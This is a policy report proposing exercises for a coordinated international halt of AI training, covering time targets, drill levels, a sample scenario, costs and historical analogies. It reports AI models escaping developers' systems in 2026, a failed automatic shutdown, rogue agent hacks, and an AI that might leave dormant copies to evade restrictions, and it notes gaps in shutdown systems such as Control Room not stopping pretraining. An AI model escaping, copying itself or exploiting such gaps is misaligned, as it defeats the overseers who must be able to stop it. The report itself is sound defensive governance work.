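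A provisional stop would partly solve this problem, because governments could pause the computing briefly while experts examined the evidence. OpenAI adopted a rule like this for its own staff in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes two time targets. The monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The oil-sharing treaty has a similar default, since its measures take effect unless members vote to block them.

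Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that their proposed agreement can change quickly. Under their draft treaty, an Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Two governments can confer faster than ten, but either could presumably block a halt, including one prompted by its own company's model. Letting either member order a provisional 48-hour stop, which both would have to agree to extend, would reduce that risk but make false alarms more likely.

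Deciding to halt could easily take longer than all the technical steps combined. IEA members took 11 days to decide on their stock release in March 2026, even though they already had a written procedure and had made five earlier releases.

### The stops of 2026

In 2026 one government and two companies each stopped some AI activity, which gives some evidence about two steps of a halt, the order and the stop itself. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that on 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the order as a directive to halt foreign use of the models, Mythos and Fable.

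The US government therefore found a legal power it could use at once, although the power was meant for controlling exports. But the order applied to finished models that customers were using, and to one company under US jurisdiction. A power over exports might not cover a training run entirely within the country. Other governments would have to find out whether they have any suitable power, and they can do that without waiting for an emergency.

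The companies' pauses were closer to an AI halt because they stopped training. OpenAI suspended some training for two weeks in the summer, after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). After the escape on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

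In that escape, the alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and nobody ended the run by hand for another two and a half hours. Most of the roughly 168 minutes therefore passed after someone had acknowledged the alert. If the August rule applied to this run, staff should have paused it within 45 minutes of the escape, so they were about two hours late. The response would still have passed a communication test, because a person answered the alert within three minutes.

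OpenAI has since described a faster system. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system for its research computers halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. As 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains, the monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to be stopped. When that job next requests output from the model, the software finds that the job no longer has permission and refuses. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request.

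This is an improvement on a manual shutdown, but the 35 seconds cover only one step in one company, and that step acts on a model's output. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error and must produce output constantly, so blocking the output stops the training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict existing text and does not need to generate any. Control Room might therefore not stop a pretraining run, and an AI halt would have to stop both kinds of training.

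A company can also pause more easily than an industry can, because rivals that agree to stop together may break competition law. OpenAI and Anthropic each decided alone. TechSpot reports that OpenAI had already helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit by supporting a call from Anthropic's chief executive to slow development. American oil companies had the same problem in the 1970s, when officials had to sit in on their meetings. A government order would give companies a better defence than a private agreement.

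### Confirming the stop and resuming

Outsiders had no established way to check the companies' pauses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan in an interview that the pauses were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all the leading developers. Anthropic has also asked for a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate.

Verification matters most between rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so each side would want proof that the other had stopped. Scher and colleagues propose finding existing chips through supply records, power consumption, intelligence work and inspections. They would also track all new chips, and then monitor what the chips do. Building that system would take far longer than any emergency allows, so it has to exist before the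 halt. Monitoring equipment could then report a stop within minutes, while an inspector would need time to travel and enter the building.

Domestic secrecy could also slow the process. Conner notes that the US government has not published its framework for testing new models, and it is unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. A foreign expert may need access to a model to verify the danger or judge whether training can safely restart.

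Gruetzemacher warns that ending containment before removing the cause recreates the original danger. OpenAI made resuming in the autumn conditional on testing its repairs and attacking its own defences again. It decided not to continue training the model that had escaped, and planned a fresh run instead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI regards a full safety case, meaning a complete argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as a goal it has not yet reached.

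Those conditions suit a company that can approve its own repairs. In an international halt, each government would have a reason to accept weak evidence about its own developers and demand strong evidence about everyone else's. Speed matters much less at this step than at the others. A deadline for restarting would put pressure on the people checking the repairs, but companies need to know that a halt will not continue by default for years. Setting a date to review the evidence would therefore be better than setting a date to restart.

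### Time targets in public health and in Europe

Public health has the best-known time targets for emergencies. The health organisation Resolve to Save Lives proposed the 7-1-7 target in 2021. Under it, a country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, notify public health authorities within one day of detection, and complete the first response measures within seven days of notification.

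Bochner and colleagues (2023) applied the target to 41 outbreaks and other health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Countries met the detection target in 54 per cent of events, the notification target in 71 per cent, the response target in 49 per cent and all three in 27 per cent. They would have met all three in about 19 per cent if success at each step had been independent, so events that went well at one step tended to go well at the others.

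Separate targets let officials see which step needs work. A country that usually notifies on time but responds late does not need more communication tests. Detection time runs from the start of the outbreak, which investigators estimate afterwards, so a country that fails to notice an outbreak scores badly. A limit that starts only when officials become aware of a problem, or finish assessing it, gives them no incentive to detect problems sooner.

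The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets time limits for a first report on a serious incident. The weakness of these limits is that each starts only when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
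| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the escape or theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. These limits are reasonable for a regulator investigating an incident, but too slow for an emergency halt, because a model that had copied itself could spread widely in five days. OpenAI's internal target of alerting its own staff within 30 minutes is a better starting point. A developer with that target could tell a government duty officer within a few hours.

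### Ten parties and a 90-day training run

Suppose ten parties must each stop their training by a deadline, and each has a 90 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the rest. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. On average nine of the ten would meet the deadline, but the halt would be incomplete about two times in three. For all ten to succeed 90 per cent of the time, each would need about a 99 per cent chance of meeting the deadline.

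The slowest party therefore matters more than the average. If nine parties stop within an hour and the tenth takes 72 hours, the average is about eight hours, but training continues somewhere for three days. Money for improving the system should go to the tenth party, even if the other nine are easier to work with.

Real parties would not be independent, because a network failure or doubtful evidence could delay them all at once. This makes complete success more likely than 35 per cent, but also makes it more likely that many fail together. Rivalry is a worse problem, because if every government waits for proof that the others have stopped, none will stop, even if each could have done so in time alone. A common stopping time, fixed in the order, would help to avoid this.

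These delays matter more the closer a training run is to finishing. In the next table, ten parties each have one 90-day run under way, and each run is at a random stage, independent of the others. The last column gives the chance that at least one run finishes before the stop takes effect.

| Delay | Comparable case | Share of a 90-day run | Chance that at least one run finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
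| 2 hours 48 minutes | OpenAI's escape of 20 September, until the manual stop | 0.1% | 1% |
| 24 hours | WHO's limit for notification | 1.1% | 11% |
| 72 hours | None | 3.3% | 29% |
| 5 days | EU limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach | 5.6% | 44% |
| 11 days | The IEA's decision of March 2026 | 12% | 73% |

During a 72-hour delay, each training run would advance by only a thirtieth of its length, which would probably make little difference to a half-finished model. The larger danger is that one of the ten developers would finish its model in that time.

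The same three days seem much longer when compared with the limits in the draft treaty. Al Ramiah and colleagues say regulators often propose 10^20 calculations a second as a figure for identifying very large computing clusters. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours, and in 72 hours it would perform about 26 times that many calculations. Real training runs are slower, but even at half speed a cluster could start and finish a banned run while ministers were still arranging a meeting.

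The right speed also depends on the reason for the halt. If a model is escaping from its developer's computers, the developer has minutes to act and cannot wait for any government. The international steps would then be used to check whether other developers' models had the same fault. If governments are worried about what the next generation of models could do, a decision within two or three days is probably fast enough, unless a training run is about to finish. A halt procedure could reasonably have an urgent timetable and a slower one, and officials could keep on file the dates when developers expect their runs to finish, so that they know which timetable to use.

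### Fast results that are still failures

People who know how their performance will be scored can improve the score without improving the response. The easiest way is to start timing late. A developer might call the first days of an incident an internal review and count the time only from when that review ends. It could also meet the notification deadline by sending the authorities an almost empty form, which would leave them unable to act.

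A developer could also evade an order to stop by ending the named job within seconds and continuing from a saved copy of the model at another computing centre. Scoring only the named job would count this as a success, so the inspectors would have to measure all of the developer's large-scale computing. Under OpenAI's rule about false alarms, staff who have 30 minutes to either dismiss an alert or stop an expensive run may be too willing to dismiss it. An independent reviewer could reduce this risk by checking a sample of the dismissed alerts.

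A procedure that makes a halt too easy to trigger also fails. If any one of ten parties could trigger a halt, and each had a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year would be 40 per cent. Each would cost the developers money and reduce the trust that the system depends on. After several false alarms, officials might delay a genuine halt while they checked for another mistake. A hostile government or criminal group could also raise a false alarm on purpose to slow its rivals.

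Gomez and colleagues found that certain harms, such as the psychological effects of chatbots on a small share of their users, are always present and always cross borders. A rule that triggered escalation whenever such harm was present would produce false alarms every day, and people would soon ignore it. The researchers recommend triggering escalation when the rate or severity of the harm changes unusually, as banks do with fraud.

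Systems that stop everything when they break down involve a similar trade-off. Under Control Room's design, a technical fault can interrupt all of OpenAI's frontier research, which is a reasonable risk for one company to accept. If an international version connected every developer to a single switch, one fault or successful attack could stop the whole industry. Separate national switches would be slower to coordinate but safer.

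A fair score for a halt procedure would include how long each step takes, how often the parties fail to stop when the danger is real, and how often they stop when it is not. The acceptable balance between the two errors differs between steps. A one-hour pause in a single laboratory disrupts little work, so developers can accept many false alarms there. An order to stop training in ten countries needs much stronger evidence, even if gathering it takes another day.

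## A programme of exercises for a coordinated AI halt

Governments could rehearse an AI halt at three levels: an unannounced test of contacts, a functional exercise that ends with an order, and a full-scale exercise that stops a real computing job. This proposed programme draws on the record of the oil, nuclear and health exercises, and no government has adopted it. Its time limits and frequencies are starting points that governments could correct after early exercises.

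### Existing proposals

The most direct published proposal for halt drills is in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* by ControlAI, a campaign group. It recommends shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that do not comply. ControlAI compares this with the hotline between Moscow and Washington, which operators still test every hour. The hotline is a good model for testing contacts, because a test message takes almost no effort. It is a weaker argument for shutting down every AI service, which would interrupt many people's work and might leave training runs untouched. Five minutes is also too short for an inspector to confirm much.

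Other proposals call for discussion-based exercises. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends regular tabletop exercises for AI companies, computing providers and government agencies, so that staff remember the procedures and the lessons of earlier near misses. It also suggests that a company could call on outside experts in an emergency if it has already vetted them. Vetting can take weeks, so an exercise should check that these experts' clearance is current.

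In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked plans for responding to AI incidents third among all security work for cost-effectiveness. The ranking is based on their opinions, and some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from its advice.

At least one developer, OpenAI, has promised drills, and its first safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, gave a team the job of managing them. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when it was needed on 20 September 2026. A drill can find that kind of fault only if it uses the real shutdown system.

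The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, would require large AI companies to keep a working means of shutting down their systems. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. The company would have to confirm that it had obeyed, and the department would check by audit, remote data or inspection. However, the bill does not require anyone to practise, so a company could end up using its shutdown system for the first time in an emergency.

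Under the bill, a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This would make drills less risky for companies, because they could repair a fault found in a drill within that period without a penalty.

### The three levels

| | Level 1: contact test | Level 2: functional exercise | Level 3: full-scale exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Duty officers in governments, developers and large computing centres | Also technical experts, lawyers and the ministers or officials who would sign an order | Also computing centre engineers and inspectors from other countries |
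| Frequency | Monthly, at a random hour | Yearly, on an unannounced day within a two-week window | Every two years, for 24 to 36 hours |
| What is scored | A reply within 30 minutes and, in some tests, a call within two hours from someone who can order a stop | Time for each step, agreement between the orders, and whether the decision fits the evidence | Time until the last machine stops, whether the job restarts elsewhere, and whether inspectors reach the right conclusion |
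| Evaluators | A small shared secretariat | Officials from two other countries and an outsider who did not write the scenario | An independent team that includes experts from rival countries |
| What is published | Each country's response rate and times, within a month | Times, failures and corrections, with an owner and deadline for each, within three months | The same, plus the inspectors' errors, but no technical secrets |

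Level 1 adds one requirement to the usual communication test. In a few tests a year, the duty officer must get a senior official to call the secretariat back. An officer who replies in five minutes but cannot find anyone with the power to act would fail these tests. The secretariat should not announce in advance which tests require the callback, and should keep them few because senior officials would soon resent having to call every month.

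The tests need to be frequent because a short run of good results proves little. A contact point that answers 90 per cent of the time has a 66 per cent chance of passing four tests in a row. Its chance of passing every test falls below 5 per cent only after 29 tests, which would take about seven years with quarterly tests and less than two and a half with monthly ones. Detecting this level of unreliability matters because ten parties that are each 90 per cent reliable would usually fail to complete a halt on time.

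At Level 2, a developer reports an invented incident to its government, which warns the other governments. Experts examine the evidence, ministers decide, and lawyers draft an order under existing legal powers. The developer's staff identify the computing jobs they would stop, but leave them running. A deputy may stand in for a minister only if the deputy could sign the order in a real emergency.

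Basing an exercise on real legal powers would quickly expose gaps in them. The House bill, for example, lists stopping a model's output and ending users' access among the possible orders, but does not mention training. It would allow orders only after an incident, and only against companies that offer their models to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Another bill from the same day, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend training. Reading the bills is enough to find these differences, but an exercise would show whether officials in several countries can work around them in a few hours.

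About half of the Level 2 scenarios should be false alarms. If every warning is real, participants can score well by always ordering a halt, and they get no practice in rejecting a weak case. Evaluators should judge each decision by the evidence available at the time, because a reasonable precaution can prove unnecessary.

In a Level 3 exercise, a developer stops a training job whose result nobody needs. The developer could retrain a small, old model on public text, using about 1,000 chips at two sites. Its engineers would stop the job with the same system they would use in an emergency. At least some of these exercises should use a pretraining run, because a system like OpenAI's Control Room might not stop that kind of job.

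A large AI system cannot be shut down at a single point because it runs across many computers, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains. Evaluators should therefore time the shutdown until the last machine stops, and check that the system has not resumed from a saved copy.

The inspectors need a separate test, in which they would study power use and network traffic, visit at least one site and report what had stopped. In some exercises, the organisers should secretly keep a tenth of the job running. Otherwise, an inspector could get a perfect score by always reporting that everything had stopped. The IAEA's assistance team faced a similar test in Las Vegas in 2019, when it had to find hidden radioactive sources.

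Organisers should plant several violations of different sizes to measure how often verification methods, such as those in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), work in practice. An exercise with a single planted violation would give only one result.

### Choosing what should go wrong

Organisers who invent problems from memory tend to repeat familiar ones. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes a more systematic method that engineers use in aviation and rail. Analysts list the commands that keep a system safe and consider four ways each could lead to harm. The table gives examples for an order to halt training.

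| Failure | Example | Inject that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives the order | Each government waits for another to act first | One important government does not answer |
| Someone gives a wrong or unnecessary order | The order names the wrong job, or the warning was false | A computing centre receives an incorrect job number |
| The order comes at the wrong time | Two countries read the stopping time in different time zones | Orders arrive in local time |
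| The order lasts too long or not long enough | One developer restarts while the others are still waiting | A developer announces that it has fixed the fault |

The analysts then work out why each failure might happen. In one of Mylius's examples, staff detect an attempt to steal data but delay the shutdown because the company is under commercial pressure to finish its research. An exercise could recreate this by having an executive ask the duty engineer to wait another hour before shutting down.

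Mylius suggests that companies share such scenarios with governments for use in tabletop exercises. This would probably produce more realistic injects than officials could write alone, although companies might leave out the scenarios that embarrass them most. The analysis need not take much staff time. In a trial at Google cited by Mylius, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects behind at least four major incidents that earlier analysis would probably have prevented. A halt involving several governments would take longer to analyse.

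### A sample scenario

This 30-hour scenario is for a Level 3 exercise. Developer X is in State A, and Developer Y is in State B. X trains its model at a computing centre in State C and at a second site in State A. State D has its own developer. The unimportant job stands in for X's training run. The governments' common stopping time is 12 hours after the exercise starts.

| Time | Inject | What evaluators look for |
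|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | X tells State A that a model in training may have sent data outside the company. The log covers only six minutes and might show a routine security test. | Whether A asks if X has paused the job, and warns other governments before it is certain |
| 0:45 | A journalist asks State B whether an AI has "escaped" in State A. | Whether B had already heard from A |
| 2:00 | Y reports similar network traffic, but the times do not match those in X's log. | Whether experts in both countries compare the original data |
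| 4:00 | X's lawyers dispute the evidence. They blame a contractor's test and refuse to show the logs to foreign experts. | What evidence A can legally demand, and how quickly |
| 6:00 | State D has not answered three messages. Its embassy explains that the minister is travelling. | Whether the others try another channel, and whether they go ahead without D |
| 8:00 | A technical report puts the chance that the model has copied itself at 60 per cent. X expects to finish training in 20 hours. | Whether ministers decide, and whether their orders agree |
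| 11:00 | The computing centre in State C receives an order with the wrong job number. | Whether the operator queries it or stops the wrong job |
| 13:00 | Power use at X's second site rises. The organisers have secretly restarted part of the job there. | Whether the inspectors notice |
| 20:00 | State D answers, but wants proof that the others have stopped before it acts. | What proof the others can send, and how soon |
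| 26:00 | X reports that it has fixed the fault and will restart in two hours. State A agrees and State B objects. | Whether anyone knows who may order a restart |

The ambiguous opening is modelled on the Institute for Security and Technology's 2025 simulation. Governments should first ask X whether it has already stopped the job itself, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule might require. If it has, they have more time to examine the evidence.

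State D's government would have to agree in advance to stay silent, and only the lead evaluator should know of the agreement. Otherwise nobody could tell a scripted silence from a communications failure. A rule that counts silence as consent, like the IEA's, would let the other states proceed, but it would not stop any computers in State D. The other states would still have to decide whether a partial halt was worthwhile.

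If ministers refuse to order a halt at the eighth hour, the evaluators should record that decision before the organisers supply stronger evidence and continue the exercise. The early oil-sharing tests skipped this stage.

The disagreement over restarting has no correct answer yet. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a proposal for AI developers, would let them resume only when they reached certain safety thresholds, but someone must still judge whether they have. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI system resisting control might leave dormant copies on other devices and start again once the restrictions eased. State B would therefore have good reason to ask about copies elsewhere, even if X had repaired its own network. Participants should pass this part if they discover that nobody has clear authority and keep the job stopped until they agree on a procedure.

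### What a stop would cost

The direct cost of a stop is roughly the number of idle chips times the hours lost times the hourly price of renting a chip. In August 2026 the median advertised price of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, was about $3.38 an hour. Offers ranged from $1.49 on some marketplaces to $12.29 at the largest cloud companies. The estimates below assume that restarting the job takes another two hours after the stop.

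| Job | Time lost | At $1.49 | At $3.38 | At $12.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips, stopped for 6 hours | 8 hours | $12,000 | $27,000 | $98,000 |
| 100,000 chips, stopped for 6 hours | 8 hours | $1.2 million | $2.7 million | $9.8 million |
| 100,000 chips, stopped for 24 hours | 26 hours | $3.9 million | $8.8 million | $32 million |

These figures may be too high or too low. Rental prices cover the owner's profit and electricity that idle chips would not use, so they may overstate the cost to a company that owns its chips. But newer chips cost more, and the estimates leave out any income a developer loses by releasing a model later. A 90-day run on 100,000 chips would cost about $730 million at the median price, and an eight-hour interruption would waste less than 0.4 per cent of that.

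In a small exercise, staff would cost much more than idle chips. If 300 people took part for two days at $1,000 a day each, and ten people spent a year preparing at $200,000 each, staff would cost $2.6 million, almost 100 times the cost of idling 1,000 chips for eight hours at the median price. Chip costs are therefore a poor reason to avoid Level 3, though they do justify beginning with a small job.

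Under the House bill, a company that disobeyed a shutdown order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. At the median price, renting a cluster of about 250,000 chips for a day costs that much, so the owner of a larger cluster might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to leave the chips idle. An exercise with an unimportant job would not reveal this weakness, because the company would have no reason to disobey.

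### Keeping the exercise safe

Every exercise message should begin and end with the word "exercise" and carry a reference number. The recipient should check the reference number by calling a contact already on file, because an attacker could put a false telephone number in the message. Participants also need a separate phrase that means a real emergency has begun and the exercise must stop.

Labels alone cannot prevent an expensive mistake, so engineers should restrict the order to the chosen job before the exercise begins. A wrong job number then cannot stop anything else. In the sample scenario, an operator who accepted the incorrect order would fail the test without interrupting anyone's work.

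A real AI system might misbehave during the exercise. The House bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" from the incidents that companies must report. The exclusion makes sense for behaviour that a test deliberately provokes, but a company could also use it to dismiss an unexpected problem. Participants should agree beforehand to treat anything outside the written scenario as real until someone proves otherwise.

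If the exercise job contains no secrets, foreign inspectors could examine its power readings, network traffic and identity without seeing a valuable model's weights or the methods behind it. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, urge governments to improve security for both weights and methods. The exercise job should therefore run in a separate part of the building, away from the developer's important work.

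Companies may also worry about what becomes public. The House bill would exempt the confidential information they give the government from freedom-of-information laws. The exemption might encourage them to be candid, but it could also hide every failure. The participants should agree before the exercise which times and results they will publish, because a company that has just failed will want to publish less.

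Organisers must not turn off monitoring or open a gap in a network to make the exercise easier. Even a test can be unsafe, as when OpenAI's models escaped during an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026. A separate team should keep watching the developer's other jobs throughout the exercise. Afterwards, engineers should remove any temporary accounts, and an outsider should check that they have.

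### Practising before there is a treaty

Level 1 and 2 exercises do not need a treaty. Governments, developers and computing centres already have people who could answer a message, and each government has some legal powers, even if they do not fit an AI halt well. Participants cannot test a treaty's voting rules, though, until governments have written them.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that governments should build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping AI development, before they agree on whether a halt is necessary. They want an eventual halt, so governments that oppose one may distrust the proposal. Separating the ability to stop from the decision to stop is still useful, because a government can test its contacts and legal powers without promising to stop anything.

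Scher and colleagues also recommend starting with measures that build confidence and transparency, then working towards a full agreement. Two governments could begin with a shared contact list and monthly tests. Their exercises could then help them write the treaty. For example, if a Level 2 exercise ended in an argument about restarting, the negotiators would know they needed a clause about it.

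Voluntary exercises would probably make the world look better prepared than it is, because the governments and companies least willing to halt are also the least likely to take part. Published results should therefore report how the participants performed and list the important developers and computing centres that were absent.

### The risk of false confidence

A harder objection is that drills could persuade people that a halt would work when it would not. A company may willingly stop an old model that nobody needs in a drill, yet resist stopping its most valuable training run. The drill would show that its engineers can stop a model, but give little evidence of whether its executives would let them stop a valuable one.

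Organisers could narrow this gap after a few successful exercises. A developer could give the evaluators a list of real jobs and let them choose one to interrupt for an hour, without telling the staff which. Including two hours for restarting, the interruption would cost about $1 million for a 100,000-chip job at the median price. It would test a company's willingness to accept a small loss, but not a long halt that might let a competitor overtake it.

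Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know the damage will be manageable. Interrupting a real job would give them some evidence of that. But a harmless one-hour stop could make officials underestimate the damage from a long one. The published results should therefore include the size of the job, the length of the stop and how much notice participants had.

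## Whether rehearsing a halt reassures or alarms rival states

The United States and China would each stop training AI models more readily if they believed the other would stop too. An exercise could strengthen or weaken that belief. Europe's rules for observing military exercises suggest how a rehearsal might reassure a rival. A NATO exercise in 1983 is the best-known warning that a rehearsal can alarm a rival, though historians disagree about whether it alarmed anyone.

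### The case for reassurance

A government that wants a joint halt still has to guess whether its rival will stop. Suppose, for illustration, that it values a joint halt at 10, a continued race at 4, racing on while the rival stops at 7, and stopping alone at 0. If the chance that the rival stops is p, stopping has an expected value of 10p and continuing has an expected value of 7p + 4(1 − p). Stopping is better when p exceeds four-sevenths, or about 57 per cent. A government that puts the chance at 50 per cent will keep racing, but it will stop if an exercise raises its estimate to 65 per cent.

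A joint exercise could raise the estimate because foreign inspectors would watch engineers end a computing job and then search for any part still running. A government that planned to cheat would not want inspectors to practise in its computing centres, so letting them in is some evidence of good faith. Officials would also get to know their counterparts before a real emergency. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" by then.

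### The case for alarm

If one bloc rehearses alone, its rivals see officials practising how to find large computing centres, check whether they have stopped and deal with a country that refuses to halt. A bloc that wanted to force a halt on other countries would practise the same things. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would also produce a list of AI chips, which military planners would want when choosing targets.

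An exercise can also reveal how a country controls its computing. Anyone who learns which message makes a computing centre stop could use it to sabotage the centre. Even talks carry some of this risk. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' view that AI safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The officials meant this as an argument for the talks, but it could also lead a Chinese security official to refuse them.

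A government could also use the exercise to deceive observers, stopping an unimportant computing job in front of them while its most valuable training run continued elsewhere. Its engineers would learn what the inspectors overlook. Deception was common in simulated AI races.

Some governments might not want a joint halt at all. If the government in the example valued racing on alone at 12 instead of 7, it would do better to continue no matter how likely its rival was to stop. Drills could not change that, and a rival that suspected this preference would have good reason to distrust the exercise.

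### Able Archer, November 1983

Able Archer was a yearly exercise in which NATO headquarters staff practised the procedure for releasing nuclear weapons. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) describes the 1983 scenario, in which a war that began in Yemen drew in the superpowers, and Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway fell to the Soviet side. That year's exercise ran from 7 to 11 November. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) uses a US Air Force report to correct an account in which it began on 2 November.

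In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers with access to secret intelligence, reviewed the episode. It concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". The board considered the Soviet military reaction, which included an alert of aircraft in East Germany and Poland, unprecedented. The National Security Archive, a research group that obtained the review after a 12-year effort, calls it the strongest evidence so far that the danger was real. The CIA had played down the danger in 1984.

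Miles (2020) disputes this in *The War Scare That Wasn't*. The story depends partly on Project RYaN, a Soviet intelligence programme to detect preparations for a surprise attack. Miles finds that the programme was nowhere near operational in November 1983, and that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly.

The American board could see what Soviet forces did but had to infer what Soviet leaders feared. Miles has evidence from the Warsaw Pact side, but officers who recognised a routine exercise may not have known what a few men in Moscow believed. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that an exercise can alarm a rival without the organisers noticing, but it does not establish that this one nearly caused a war.

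Able Archer is also an imperfect comparison. A government that misreads a nuclear exercise may have minutes to decide whether to attack, while one that misreads an AI halt exercise would more probably hide chips or speed up its training. That response is less dangerous at first but harder for others to notice. The exercise did not make the Soviet Union trust NATO more in either account of 1983, so even Miles's version is no evidence that a one-sided rehearsal reassures rivals.

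### Notice and observers in Europe

Three years later, 35 states agreed on the Stockholm Document, which required notice of large military exercises in Europe. The Vienna Documents, first adopted in 1990, extended the rules and lowered the thresholds. All of these documents were political commitments, not treaties. The table omits the separate thresholds for landings from the air or sea.

| Rule | Stockholm Document, 1986 | Vienna Document, 2011 version |
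|---|---|---|
| Written notice | 42 days | 42 days |
| Size that requires notice | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 heavy guns |
| Size that requires an invitation to observers | 17,000 troops | 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 heavy guns |
| Inspections each state must accept | Up to three a year | Up to three a year |

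States could not refuse these inspections. The Soviet Union had long treated foreign inspection of its territory as spying, but in August 1987 it let American officers inspect an exercise near Minsk. Relations were improving for other reasons too, and nobody can say how much the inspections helped.

The rules had a gap that matters for AI. A state that gave its own troops no warning of an exercise had to notify other states only when the exercise began, and had to invite observers only if it lasted more than 72 hours. From 2013 Russia held a series of very large exercises at short notice. One, announced on 26 February 2014, involved about 150,000 troops. The next day, Russian soldiers without insignia seized Crimea's parliament.

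Governments could also avoid scrutiny by declaring troop numbers below the thresholds. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise in September 2017, just below the 13,000 that would have required them to invite observers. Western governments thought the true number was several times higher. In February 2022 the two countries held another exercise in Belarus. Ukraine used a Vienna procedure that entitles a state to an explanation of unusual military activity within 48 hours, but Russia did not give one. On 24 February, Russian troops who had come for the exercise invaded Ukraine from Belarus.

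This case is the strongest historical support for the alarm argument, because the exercise hid preparations for an attack. Notice rules were still useful, since Ukraine could recognise Russia's silence as a warning only because a rule required Russia to answer. But notice and observers reassure governments only while the country holding the exercise wants to reassure them.

The Stockholm rules would probably not have covered Able Archer, because a headquarters exercise moves few troops. Rules for AI exercises would have the same weakness if they counted chips or participants. A tabletop exercise in which 12 ministers rehearse disabling a rival's computing centres would be much more alarming than an engineering test on 1,000 chips. Governments should therefore base notice on what an exercise rehearses.

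### The oil exercise in Ningbo

In January 2015 the IEA ran an Emergency Response Exercise in China for the first time. China was the world's largest oil importer but not one of the agency's 29 members. *IEA holds first Emergency Response Exercise in China* (McAleavey, 2015) describes a two-day event in Ningbo with more than 70 participants from 13 countries, including representatives of the Chinese government and industry. They learned the agency's emergency procedures and then worked out responses to two invented supply disruptions. Britain and BP China supported the exercise.

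This arrangement gave China a respectable role as host, and everyone took the training and worked on the scenarios together. In November 2015 China became an association country of the IEA, a status that brings cooperation without the duty to release oil stocks. The exercise may have helped, but China and the IEA were already moving closer.

Working on a scenario with other countries did not commit China to acting with them. In September 2021 it auctioned oil from its state reserve for the first time, on its own timetable. Cooperation is also easier on oil than on an AI halt, because all oil importers benefit when one of them releases stocks, whereas a country that stops training AI may benefit its rivals at its own expense. Ningbo is good evidence that an outsider will attend a discussion of a shared problem, but weak evidence that it would let foreigners inspect its computing centres.

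### How China plans for AI emergencies

China would bring its own emergency procedures to a joint exercise. Its emergency law sets out four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Officials are now extending this system to AI. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as risks to monitor and prevent. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that the country needed early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

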